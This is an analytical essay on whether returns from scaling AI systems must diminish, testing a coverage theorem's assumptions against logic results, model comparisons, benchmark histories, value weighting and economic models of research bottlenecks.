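Even with the repair, the result is only that every system leaves some sentence undecided, and that sentence can differ from system to system. If T_n leaves ρ_n undecided, the next theory can decide it by adding it as an axiom. Salehi (2023), in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, repeats this step to build an infinite chain of stronger and stronger theories.

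In some series of theories, every sentence is eventually decided. We can arrange all sentences of arithmetic in a list and let T_n consist of basic arithmetic plus the correct answers to the first n. Each T_n meets Majumdar's conditions, since it adds only finitely many true axioms, and by Rosser's theorem each leaves some sentence undecided. But T_k and every later theory decide the kth sentence, so coverage of the logic tasks tends to 100%, whatever their weights. Majumdar calls the undecided sentences a "persistent" frontier, but in this series no sentence stays undecided permanently.

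No program could generate this series, because that would take a method for answering every question of arithmetic. If a program can generate the theories in a series one after another, it can also list all the axioms of their union. The union is consistent, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so it would already exist in one of the theories. By Rosser's theorem, the union therefore leaves some sentence ρ* undecided, and so does every theory in the series.

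Tarski's theorem extends the conclusion to some series of theories that no program can generate. If the theories prove only true sentences and a formula of arithmetic can define their union, then the union leaves out some true sentence of arithmetic.

The effect on coverage depends on the combined weight of the sentences that stay undecided. There are infinitely many of them, since "ρ* and 1 = 1", "ρ* and 2 = 2" and so on are undecidable too. If they make up one task in a thousand, coverage can never exceed 0.999, but if their combined weight is zero, coverage can still tend to 1.

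By the main theorem, gains tend to zero in either case. Majumdar states that the logical part "is not used to prove" diminishing returns.

### How common unprovable sentences are

If most sentences were unprovable, they might carry a lot of weight. In *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* (2005), Calude and Jürgensen claimed that, for a theory that contains arithmetic and proves only true sentences, the probability that a true sentence of length n is provable tends to zero as n grows. They also claimed that the probability that a sentence of length n is true stays above zero.

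Calude and Jürgensen's argument builds on Gregory Chaitin's idea that a theory cannot prove theorems much more complex than its axioms. This fails for ordinary complexity because theories of arithmetic prove every sentence of the form "n + 1 = 1 + n", and those sentences can be arbitrarily complex. Calude and Jürgensen instead measured complexity minus length. They argued that this difference has an upper limit for theorems, and that the share of strings within such a limit approaches zero as the strings get longer.

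The argument for the limit relies on the syntax of the language, which unprovable sentences also follow, so the limit cannot separate them from theorems. Salehi also refutes the limit directly. For any sentence S, the sentence "a contradiction implies S" is provable in every theory. It is longer than S by a fixed amount, and a program that prints it needs only a small change to print S alone. So if complexity minus length is very high for S, it is nearly as high for this theorem. Calude and Jürgensen's results give strings for which this difference is as large as we like, so it has no upper limit for theorems.

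The claim about probabilities also fails. Monroe (2022), in *Average-Case Hardness of Proving Tautologies and Theorems*, considers sentences of the form "the string x has non-zero length". These are true and easy to prove, and they make up a fixed positive share of all sentences of a given length if the language allows x to be written in binary.

A weaker result still holds. *Ruling Out Short Proofs of Unprovable Sentences is Hard* (Monroe, 2023) proves that the share of sentences of length n that are true but unprovable stays above a positive constant. The proof uses sentences stating, for a given string x, that no program at most half as long as x prints x. Nearly all of these sentences are true, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Among strings of 100 bits, fewer than one in 500 trillion can be printed by a program that short.

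But by Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, a theory can prove these sentences only for strings up to a certain length. Otherwise, a short program could search through all proofs for the first string of length n that the theory proves to have no program shorter than n/2, and print it. That program contains only the number n and a fixed search procedure, so for large n it is much shorter than n/2, which contradicts what the theory proved.

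The positive share may be extremely small. Writing the sentence takes a fixed number of bits, b, in addition to x, so sentences of this form make up 2^−b of all sentences of their length. If b is 100, that is about one in 10^30. The proof establishes this share only as a lower bound, since other kinds of sentences may be unprovable too.

It is also a share of sentences, not of tasks. A probability distribution cannot give equal weight to infinitely many sentences, so the task distribution μ must put nearly all its weight on sentences below some length. Chaitin's theorem gives examples of unprovable sentences only above a length that depends on the theory, and that length may be greater for a stronger theory. The questions people ask also matter more than the sentences the language can express. Calude and Jürgensen remarked that incompleteness seemed largely irrelevant to mainstream mathematics.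 If so, the sentences in these proofs carry little weight in any task distribution based on the questions mathematicians ask.

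## Whether larger models keep what smaller models could solve

Majumdar's theorem assumes that a larger system solves every task a smaller one solves, so a single exception violates this nesting assumption. Researchers can test it by giving both models the same questions and looking for any that only the smaller one gets right. They find such questions whenever they look, but many are hard to interpret because a model's answer to any one question depends partly on chance.

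### Chance differences between training runs

A number called the seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the model's starting parameters and the order of the examples. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) measured how much the seed matters for BERT, an early language model that researchers pretrain on general text and then finetune for a particular task. For each of five sizes of BERT, from MINI to LARGE, they pretrained 10 models with different seeds, then finetuned each one five times with different seeds, giving 50 finetuned models per size.

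The main test was MNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Changing only the finetuning seed changed about 8% of the answers but barely affected overall accuracy, so comparing a single model of each size is misleading. One LARGE model did worse than one BASE model, the next size down, on 4.5% of the questions and better on 7%. But two equally accurate BASE models that disagree on 8% of the questions may each be right on up to 4% where the other is wrong. Most of LARGE's apparent losses could therefore be noise.

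Zhong and colleagues instead compared success rates, the share of models of a given size that answered a question correctly. These rates also vary by chance, so they estimated how many false losses to expect. They formed two mixed groups, each with half of the small models and half of the large ones. Both groups have the same expected success rate on every question, so any difference between them is due to chance. They then subtracted the share of questions with losses between the mixed groups from the share with losses between the two sizes. The result is a lower bound on the share of questions where the larger size really is worse.

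On 4.2% of MNLI questions, LARGE's success rate was at least 40 points below MINI's. Groups that mixed runs of both models differed that much on only about 0.35% of questions. LARGE was therefore truly worse on at least 3.9% of the questions, even though it was 10 points more accurate overall. On 0.48% of the questions, MINI was right with all ten pretraining seeds and LARGE was wrong with all ten, which would happen by chance on about two questions in a hundred million.

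Some of these questions had wrong reference answers. The first author checked a sample without knowing which questions LARGE had lost, and judged the reference answer wrong for 9% of the clearest losses, compared with 5% of other questions. The answers for another 17% of the clearest losses were debatable. Most were correct, so nesting fails for these models. The 4% figure is mainly of historical interest, because BERT-LARGE has only a few hundred million parameters.

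### Question types on which larger models do worse

Larger models can miss scattered questions that smaller models got right while still improving on every kind of task, but under inverse scaling they do worse on a whole kind of task. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of hindsight neglect, where a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given its odds. The prompt begins with worked examples in which good bets happened to win and bad ones happened to lose. The model is then given a bet whose outcome does not match its odds, and it will answer wrongly if it has learned from the examples to judge bets by their outcomes. Accuracy starts near random guessing and falls below it at around 10^22 operations of training compute.

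Such a decline may reverse. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, note that when Wei and colleagues tested a wider range of models in 2023, accuracy on many inverse-scaling tasks fell and then rose with scale. Saxena and colleagues looked for inverse scaling on ordinary tests, using 29,386 questions about images and 19 models from four families. They compared every pair of models within a family on each type of question, and counted a case whenever the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly than the larger one.

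They found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. When they compared only the smallest and largest models in the three families with more than two sizes, the share fell to 9 in 666, or 1.4%. A larger model may therefore do worse than a slightly smaller one on some type of question, but it rarely does worse than a much smaller one.

In one case the solved-task sets were nested in the wrong order. On 132 questions about detecting fake images, a 2-billion-parameter model answered 30 correctly that a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family got wrong, and the larger model solved nothing that the smaller one had missed. (The larger model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.)

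The study had one set of answers from each model, so it could not correct for training noise as Zhong and colleagues did. Only 133 of the 375 cases pass a conventional significance test, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. Three authors also checked 127 questions that a smaller model had answered correctly and a larger one had not, and judged 84% to be genuine errors by the larger model. The rest had faulty or ambiguous reference answers. Size may not have caused the genuine errors, because models in the same family can also differ in their training data and in the component that processes images.

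Many of the losses also depended on the prompt. When Saxena and colleagues told the models to reason step by step, the larger models recovered 43.5% of the questions they had lost. About a quarter of the 375 cases remained.

### What shorter answers changed

Asking for less text can have a similar effect. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) gave 1,485 problems from five standard tests to 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. On 115 problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with 70 billion or more by an average of 28.4 percentage points. The larger models did better on 715 problems. Hakim counted even the slightest lead for the smaller models, so some of the 115 may be due to chance.

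Hakim then gave the 115 problems to three small models and four larger ones, with and without a limit on length. The limit was 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension. It cut the larger models' median response from 197 tokens to 78 and had these effects on accuracy:

| | Usual prompt | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small models | 84.4% | 81.3% |
| Larger models | 40.2% | 66.5% |
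| Small models' lead | 44.2 points | 14.8 points |

With the limit, the small models' 13.1-point lead on the grade-school mathematics problems became a 7.7-point lead for the larger models. On the science and mathematics questions from the MMLU test, the small models' 27.3-point lead became a 15.9-point lead for the larger models. The limit did not help on yes/no questions about a passage of text, where the small models stayed about 24 points ahead. Hakim suggests that answering those questions takes some elaboration, because the model has to combine information from several sentences.

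So the larger models could still solve many of these problems, but they did not do so under the usual prompt.

The length limit may not explain all of the improvement, however. Hakim chose the larger models partly because they tended to over-elaborate, and describes the reduction in the gap as an upper bound. The choice of problems could also exaggerate the effect, because the larger models had mostly answered these 115 problems incorrectly, and almost any change to the prompt could have raised their scores by changing some of the wrong answers. Rewording the prompts without limiting length would show how much of the improvement came from brevity.

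### Answers lost in updates and further training

A step in Majumdar's series can also stand for more data or better training, so nesting would have to hold when developers update a model without enlarging it. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared six pairs of older and newer models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 29 points, depending on the pair, but the newer models failed some questions that the older ones had answered correctly. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the older models had solved 43 to 125 problems, and the newer ones failed 10 to 17 of those, so each update lost at least 8% of the problems the older model had solved.

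Lucky guesses that failed to repeat do not fully explain these losses. On multiple-choice questions, most of the lost answers were ones the older model had been unsure about, but on HumanEval, the older model's confidence predicted which solutions would be lost little better than chance. However, Sheng and Lu also had only one answer from each model to each question, so they could not separate lasting losses from chance differences.

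Guessing can also inflate the measured losses on multiple-choice tests. If two models guess at random on yes/no questions, a quarter of the answers will go from right to wrong although neither model knew anything. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the number of such changes expected from guessing. It covers nearly 30 cases of post-training, the further training that turns a general text predictor into, for example, an assistant or a coding model. Losses were mostly low to moderate, and usually smaller in larger models.

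Some of those losses occurred because certain models trained heavily on code put their answers inside computer programs, where the grading software had trouble finding them. Harmon and colleagues caution that a model with a measured loss may still have the knowledge but no longer readily produce the answer.

Models can also gain and lose the same ability within one training run. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that between 6.4% and 56.1% of the questions in a test were answered correctly at some point in post-training but incorrectly at the end. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, studied this in reinforcement learning, where a model produces several answers to each problem and training makes the successful ones more likely. They repeatedly estimated the model's probability of success on each test question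 and split the overall improvement into two parts:

net gain = attained gain − unrecovered loss.

The attained gain is the average rise from the starting probability to the highest one reached so far. The unrecovered loss is the average drop from that peak to the current probability. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, the attained gain was 28.2 points and the unrecovered loss was 17.5, for a net gain of 10.7. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the attained gain and the unrecovered loss are probably both somewhat inflated, but the error cancels in the net gain.

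Much of this loss was avoidable. When Shen and colleagues also kept training the model on its own earlier correct solutions, the attained gain fell to 22.1 points, but the unrecovered loss fell to 4.5, so the net gain rose to 17.6. Growth therefore neither guarantees nor rules out capability preservation, which depends partly on how developers train the model.

### How reliable a solution has to be

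Majumdar's model treats every task as either solved or unsolved. A language model may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, so we have to choose how often it must succeed before the task counts as solved. If a smaller model succeeds on a task 95% of the time and a larger one 85% of the time, both solve it under a threshold of 80%, but only the smaller one does under a threshold of 90%. Whether the larger model solves everything the smaller one did can therefore depend on the threshold.

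*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice matters even for the best current models. Its test contains 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as counting the objects in a picture. People find the questions easy, but each is one that at least one earlier model got wrong, so the scores do not represent performance on everyday requests. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model given four attempts at each question in a group would get at least one of the 16 attempts right, and how often it would get all 16 right.

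The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but on average they got all 16 right for only 86% of the groups. Across all the models tested, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

The threshold also changes how large an improvement appears, as two pairs of successive models show:

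| Model | At least one of 16 right | Single attempt right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 93.4% | 73.7% |

From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the marginal gain is zero on the most lenient measure, which counts a group as solved after one success. The gain is 7.7 points on single attempts and 24 points on the strictest measure, so a business that needs the right answer every time would see a large improvement.

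A company's top model was not always its most reliable. Google's flagship Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 right in 80.5% of the groups, while its mid-range Gemini 4 Neon did so in 85.8%. This is weak evidence against nesting, because the margins of error overlap and the scores do not show which questions each model got wrong.

### A weaker assumption

Strict nesting is false for real models, but the theorem's main conclusion does not need it. We can replace the division into solved and unsolved tasks with a probability. Let p_n(ω) be the probability that the nth system solves task ω. Coverage is then the average success probability, weighted by how often each task comes up:

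U(n) = average of p_n(ω) over the task distribution μ.

This is the single-attempt accuracy that most tests report. It also doesn't require choosing a threshold, because it equals the share of tasks solved, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

Psychologists use a similar description of human test-takers, called item response theory. In a common version, the probability that a person with ability x answers a question correctly is

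P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(x − b))).

Here b is the difficulty of the question, a is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. If a = 1 and c = 0, a person whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. One more unit of ability raises this to 73%, and another to 88%.

If greater size always means greater ability, and a is positive for every question, then the larger model has a better chance on every question. At any threshold, the tasks it solves therefore include all those the smaller model solves. The BERT results contradict this, because LARGE was reliably wrong on some questions that MINI reliably got right. A formal model with several abilities can account for such losses, since a question may depend on an ability that has weakened while others have improved. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model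 evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) combines this approach with scaling laws. In its model, size influences several underlying abilities, and those abilities determine test scores, apart from measurement error.

The theorem's proof requires only the much weaker assumption that average success never falls from one system to the next. The marginal gains are then improvements on some tasks minus any losses on others, so they tend to zero even if the improvements on individual tasks do not.

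Even the weaker assumption sometimes fails. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, Saxena and colleagues found that the 4-billion-parameter Molmo 2 model scored 63.5% and the 8-billion-parameter version 59.3%. Occasional declines like this do not undo the result if they are limited in total. Because coverage cannot exceed 1,

sum of all rises ≤ 1 − U(1) + sum of all falls.

Coverage cannot exceed 1, so if it starts at 0.3 and all the falls in the series total 0.2, the rises total at most 0.9 and must shrink toward zero. If the total of the falls grows without limit, the rises need not shrink toward zero, but the average net gain per step still does.

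If we track the best coverage any system has reached so far, we don't need to assume that larger models keep what smaller models could solve. This record never falls, because people can keep using the older system if its successor is worse. It also cannot exceed 1, so improvements on the record must tend to zero, no matter how many tasks each new system fails that earlier systems solved.

Even so, the gains need not shrink soon. If task difficulties are spread evenly over 20 units on the item response theory scale and each new system adds one unit of ability, coverage rises by about 5 percentage points per step over most of that range. The gains taper off only as ability approaches the difficulty of the hardest tasks.

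## Whether tasks are fixed and success has a ceiling

The theorem that gains vanish still holds in a weaker form when larger systems cannot solve some tasks that smaller ones could. It also assumes that every system is scored on the same mix of tasks and that the score cannot exceed 1. These two assumptions matter more, because if either fails, gains can stay constant or keep growing.

### When users bring harder tasks

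People tend to give a better system harder work. Suppose tasks come in four levels of difficulty, and each of systems 1, 2 and 3 solves every task up to the level matching its number. Each row of the table shows the requests that one system's users send and the coverage each system would have on them.

| Requests from users of | Share at levels 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
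| System 1 | 60 / 40 / 0 / 0 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| System 2 | 20 / 40 / 40 / 0 | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| System 3 | 10 / 20 / 30 / 40 | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Every system solves 60% of its own users' requests, so a company that tracks only this figure sees no progress. Yet system 3 solves everything that system 1's users ask for, while system 1 solves only 10% of what system 3's users ask for. Whether returns fall, stay constant or rise across the three systems depends on whose requests we use. They fall on requests from system 1's users (gains of 40 points, then zero), stay constant on those from system 2's users (40, then 40), and rise on those from system 3's users (20, then 30).

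The theorem applies within each row, where the mix is fixed, but not when the mix changes with the system. If 30% of the requests to every later system are at its newest level, each system will beat its predecessor by 30 percentage points on its own users' requests, however long the series. These gains can add up to more than 1 because each is measured on a different mix. If the mix gradually settles, coverage approaches its value on the final mix, and the gains again shrink toward zero.

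### Tests that fill up

The tasks in a benchmark, a standard test that developers use to compare models, stay fixed for a while and then change. One example is Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Tier 4 began in July 2025 with 50 problems, 48 of them private, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that the best model that month solved 6.3%. The later scores below come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

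| Date | Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | original | 6.3% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | original | 31% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | revised | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | revised | 97.6% |

The score rose by 25 points in the first six months, by 57 in the next five and by 10 in the last three, when few points were left to gain. But some of the 57-point rise may come from repairs to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another seven. If the original version marked correct answers wrong on all 19, a perfect system would have scored only 62% on it, and scores levelling off near 62% would have looked like falling returns. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the original version, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and GPT-5.5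 scored about 75% on the revised one. Because the test changed, we can't use those two scores to work out how much better the newer model was.

Estimates of a ceiling can also go out of date quickly. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled many attempts by several models. GPT-5's 32 runs contributed only one problem that no other run had solved, which suggested that more attempts would add little. Within a year, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the revised version of the easier tiers, so the plateau applied only to the 2025 models.

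The ARC Prize Foundation replaces its tests deliberately. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation announced in March 2026, consists of unfamiliar games that a model has to work out without instructions. The table gives leading scores from ARC Prize (2025), ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* and ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
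|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 37.6% | – |
| June 2026 | 89.2% | 1.5% |
| July 2026 | 92.5% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| November 2026 | 95.8% | 100% |

From June onwards, progress appears to be dying out in the middle column, while the right-hand column shows the fastest progress on record. The size of September's jump on ARC-AGI-3 depends partly on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. Even the lower score is about twice July's best.

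A full score also hides further improvement. With the second kind of software, Astra needed on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median person. A successor could halve the number of actions again without raising a score of 100%.

Scores on new tests usually start low because test makers choose tasks that current models fail. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (1 September 2026) introduced 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, picked them for their importance and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. Four other models solved none, although they had scored between about 75% and 88% on Tier 4. Epoch's further attempts with larger budgets raised Astra's total to five. In total, the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run. Coverage therefore depends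 on the tester's budget as well as the tasks.

The gain is sometimes larger on the harder test. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The score rose from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, a gain of 21.5 points. When OpenAI tested flaws from the previous three months, the score rose from 5.5% to 39%, a gain of 33.5 points. OpenAI ran the second test because the older flaws might have appeared in the models' training data, so the two tests may differ in familiarity as well as difficulty.

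First Proof (2026) tries to avoid both problems by setting ten new research questions in each round. In October, GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly, two more than OpenAI's entry in the previous round. A difference of two is weak evidence about the size of the gain, because each round has only ten questions and the rounds may not be equally hard.

### Counting value instead of tasks

Coverage weights a task only by how often it comes up, not by how much a solution is worth. Suppose the tasks first solved at step k have a combined probability of 2^−k, and solving one of them is worth 3^k.

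| Step | Coverage gained | Value per task | Value gained | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 9 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 27 | 3.38 | 7.13 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 81 | 5.06 | 12.19 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | 243 | 7.59 | 19.78 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 59,049 | 57.7 | 170 |

The coverage gain halves at each step, as the theorem leads us to expect, while the value gain grows by half. By step 10 the system already solves 99.9% of requests, and the step that added less than a tenth of a percentage point was worth more than the first seven steps together. (Total value here means the average value delivered per random request.)

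The general condition is simple. If p_k is the probability of the tasks first solved at step k and v_k their value, total value stays bounded exactly when the infinite sum

p_1·v_1 + p_2·v_2 + p_3·v_3 + …

is finite. The proof of the theorem then works for value as it did for coverage, and value gains tend to zero. If value multiplies by r at each step while probability halves, the sum is finite only when r is below 2. At r = 2, every step adds exactly 1. An infinite sum does not guarantee that gains stay large, though. With v_k = 2^k/k, the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which shrink to zero while their total grows without limit.

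A maximum value per task makes the sum finite, and real tasks presumably have one. But a high maximum delays the decline. If value stops growing after step 20 in the example, the value gained per step rises from 1.5 to about 3,300 over the first twenty steps before it starts to halve.

Whenever the sum is finite, weighting tasks by value is equivalent to using a task mix in which valuable tasks come up more often. This choice can matter a lot in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A count of solved problems gives this proof the same weight as a solution to an obscure Erdős problem. For this reason, Binder (2026) argues in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* for weighting problems by importance. Such weights are partly a matter of judgement, so anyone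 who claims rising or falling returns in value has to defend the weights they use.

### Answers that the prompt does not determine

A score can also have a ceiling below 1. Subhabrata Majumdar, a different researcher from the theorem's author, derives such a ceiling in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026). Let X be the prompt and Y the output that the user wants. The entropy H(Y) measures in bits how uncertain Y is before anyone reads the prompt, and H(Y|X) measures how uncertain it remains afterwards. The reliability ceiling is the share of the uncertainty that the prompt removes:

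R* = 1 − H(Y|X)/H(Y).

If four answers are equally likely (2 bits) and the prompt rules out two of them (leaving 1 bit), R* is 0.5.

The proof uses the fact that processing a message cannot add information to it. A model computes its internal state from the prompt and its output from that state, so the output can't carry more information about Y than the prompt does, however large the model is.

R* is not an upper limit on accuracy, despite its name. Suppose the right answer is "yes" 90% of the time and the prompt contains no clue. R* is then zero, because the prompt removes no uncertainty, but a system that always answers "yes" is right 90% of the time.

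Subhabrata Majumdar divides the gap between the ceiling R* and 1 into a resolvable part and a subjective part. More context, such as a document, a test result or the user's preferences, can close the resolvable part. The subjective part remains because it reflects tastes and judgements with no fixed value. Arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified programs have neither part, so the ceiling does not restrict them. Factual questions and medical diagnosis have a resolvable part, while creative writing and open-ended advice have both.

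The paper treats all programs that pass the same tests as equivalent, since otherwise the many ways of writing a correct program would lower R*. Treating acceptable pieces of writing as equivalent would help in the same way. If a reader would be happy with any of a thousand stories, a system does not have to guess which one the reader had in mind, so the ceiling may be much higher than the entropy of the text suggests.

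As evidence, the paper compares the best scores on public benchmarks. The top score was nearly perfect on every mathematics test where the leading models' scores had clustered, while on most writing tests the scores clustered well below the maximum. That pattern fits a subjective ceiling, but it would also appear if the leading models shared a weakness in writing or if graders rarely gave full marks.

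The paper adds that generating text token by token makes long outputs less reliable, because early errors disrupt what follows. It assumes that the chance of an error at each step is at most ε and concludes that the chance of failure over L steps is at least 1 − e^(−εL). This does not follow, because a system that never errs meets the assumption and never fails. The conclusion requires an error chance of at least ε at each step.

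A ceiling on success does not by itself stop value from growing. If no system can succeed on more than 80% of attempts at any task in the value example, the value gains become 1.2, 1.8, 2.7 and so on, still growing by half at each step. The gains would stop growing only if the achievable success rate fell by at least a third at each step, which would make the most valuable tasks by far the least predictable.

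### Chollet's bound on intelligence

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, conjectured in March 2026 that intelligence itself has falling returns. The economist Noah Smith discusses the conjecture on the blog Noahpinion. Chollet regards intelligence as a conversion ratio with an optimal value, so increasing it is like "making the ball rounder" and eventually makes little difference. He grants that individual people fall short of the optimum and that machines have more speed and memory, but argues that people can get most of those advantages from external tools.

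Smith suggests that such a bound might exist because intelligence, if it extracts information from data, cannot extract more than the data contain. He cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think that trained people are already close to the limit at forecasting events such as elections, where much of the error is unavoidable. Chaos also limits forecasting, even when more data are available. If small errors in a weather forecast double every three days, halving the initial error extends the forecast by three days, and extending it by another three requires halving the error again.

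On ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed about half as many actions as the median person, who was therefore clearly not near the bound. But those games, unlike elections, have fixed rules that a player can discover. So Chollet's conjecture could be right for forecasting but wrong, or at least premature, for tasks where the answer can be found.

Even where the bound is close, small gains in efficiency can be worth a lot. Smith's post gives an example, though for another purpose. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre. The last improvements barely changed the mirror's shape, but few if any other companies can make one as smooth. In the value example too, each step changes coverage less than the previous one but is worth more.

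Smith also expects large effects from machines no smarter than people. Companies can run as many copies as they have computers for, and the copies could learn a factory's unwritten know-how by recording what its workers do. They may also find patterns too complicated for one person to grasp or explain to another. A limit on each copy's intelligence would not reduce the gain from running many copies.

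### Bottlenecks in research

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses the term "marginal returns to intelligence" for how much being smarter helps with a given task. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) calculates these returns for research. In the model, a project consists of many tasks, and the rate of progress is a type of average of the output on each. A parameter θ sets how much the weakest tasks limit progress. At θ = −1 the average is the harmonic mean, as when a journey's average speed depends mostly on its slowest stretch. If two equally weighted tasks both start with an output of 1, making one infinitely productive raises the harmonic mean only to 2.

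Suppose machines account for a third of research spending and θ is −1. If machines become ten times better at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.68. A hundredfold improvement gives 2.04, a thousandfold gives 2.18, and an infinite improvement gives 2.25. If AI can improve only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need telescopes or laboratory equipment, the limit drops to 1.44.

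The limit changes when machines also take over tasks from people. With infinitely good machines, it is 1/(2ρ/3)², where ρ is the share of current human tasks that people still do.

| Human tasks taken over | Limit on the speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 75% | 36 |
| 90% | 225 |

In this model, returns fall as machines get better at a fixed set of tasks and rise as the set widens. This resembles the value example. If each step halves the share of tasks left to people, the number of newly automated tasks also halves, while the limit on progress quadruples. With machines that are only a hundred times better, the speed-up levels off at 225 even under full automation. If people must keep a tenth of the tasks, such as running clinical trials, no machine can raise the speed-up beyond 225.

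The severity of the bottlenecks depends on θ. At θ = −1/2, the first limit in the table would be 3.4 instead of 2.25, and if θ is zero or more there is no such limit. Jones relies on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which put the typical value near −1. That study measured how people's abilities combine in teams, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. Jones adds that computers have made statistical calculations enormously faster without a comparable speed-up in economics. Pure mathematics and software are likely exceptions, because nearly all of the work is thinking. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits that expectation. Drug development, which requires long experiments, is a more typical case for the model.

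### Small advantages with large effects

Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which predates Chollet's conjecture, makes the opposite case. It answers the writer Ramez Naam and the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, who had argued that hard problems limit what AI can do. For many such problems, the computation needed rises so steeply with size that a much more powerful system can solve only slightly larger ones. Gwern replies that a slight advantage on a task may still have large consequences. A runner can win a race by a fraction of a second, and a shipping company with a profit margin of only a few per cent may greatly increase its profit by removing 1 or 2% of waste.

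Repetition enlarges an advantage further. Gwern compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game. If we treat that as a 94% chance of winning each game, Komodo wins a five-game match 99.8% of the time. (Expected scores count a draw as half a win, so the real chance of winning a single game would be lower.)

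These cases show how value can rise while measured skill barely does, as the value example requires. But in a race or a chess match, one side's gain is the other's loss. Better runners do not increase the number of gold medals, and an investor's edge shrinks once rivals buy the same system. The total value of such prizes is fixed, so the sum in the condition above is finite and everyone's combined gains must shrink toward zero, even if the leader's gains are large.

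Small advantages can also accumulate when no one loses. Jones considers an AI that raises annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, far short of the tenfold acceleration described in the paper as transformative. Over 150 years, living standards would multiply by about 15 at the lower rate and nearly 50 at the higher rate.

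## Models that predict how fast gains shrink

Majumdar's theorem doesn't predict how fast gains shrink because it makes no assumption about how common the unsolved tasks are. A model that does make one can predict how large a gain a given increase in parameters or data will bring, and that prediction can be tested against measurements.

*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) builds a model of this kind from small units called patterns, which could be facts, spellings or rules of grammar. Suppose we number the patterns from the most common to the rarest, and a system has learned the first k. If every unlearned pattern adds the same loss when it comes up, the reducible loss is proportional to the tail, meaning the combined probability of all the patterns beyond k.

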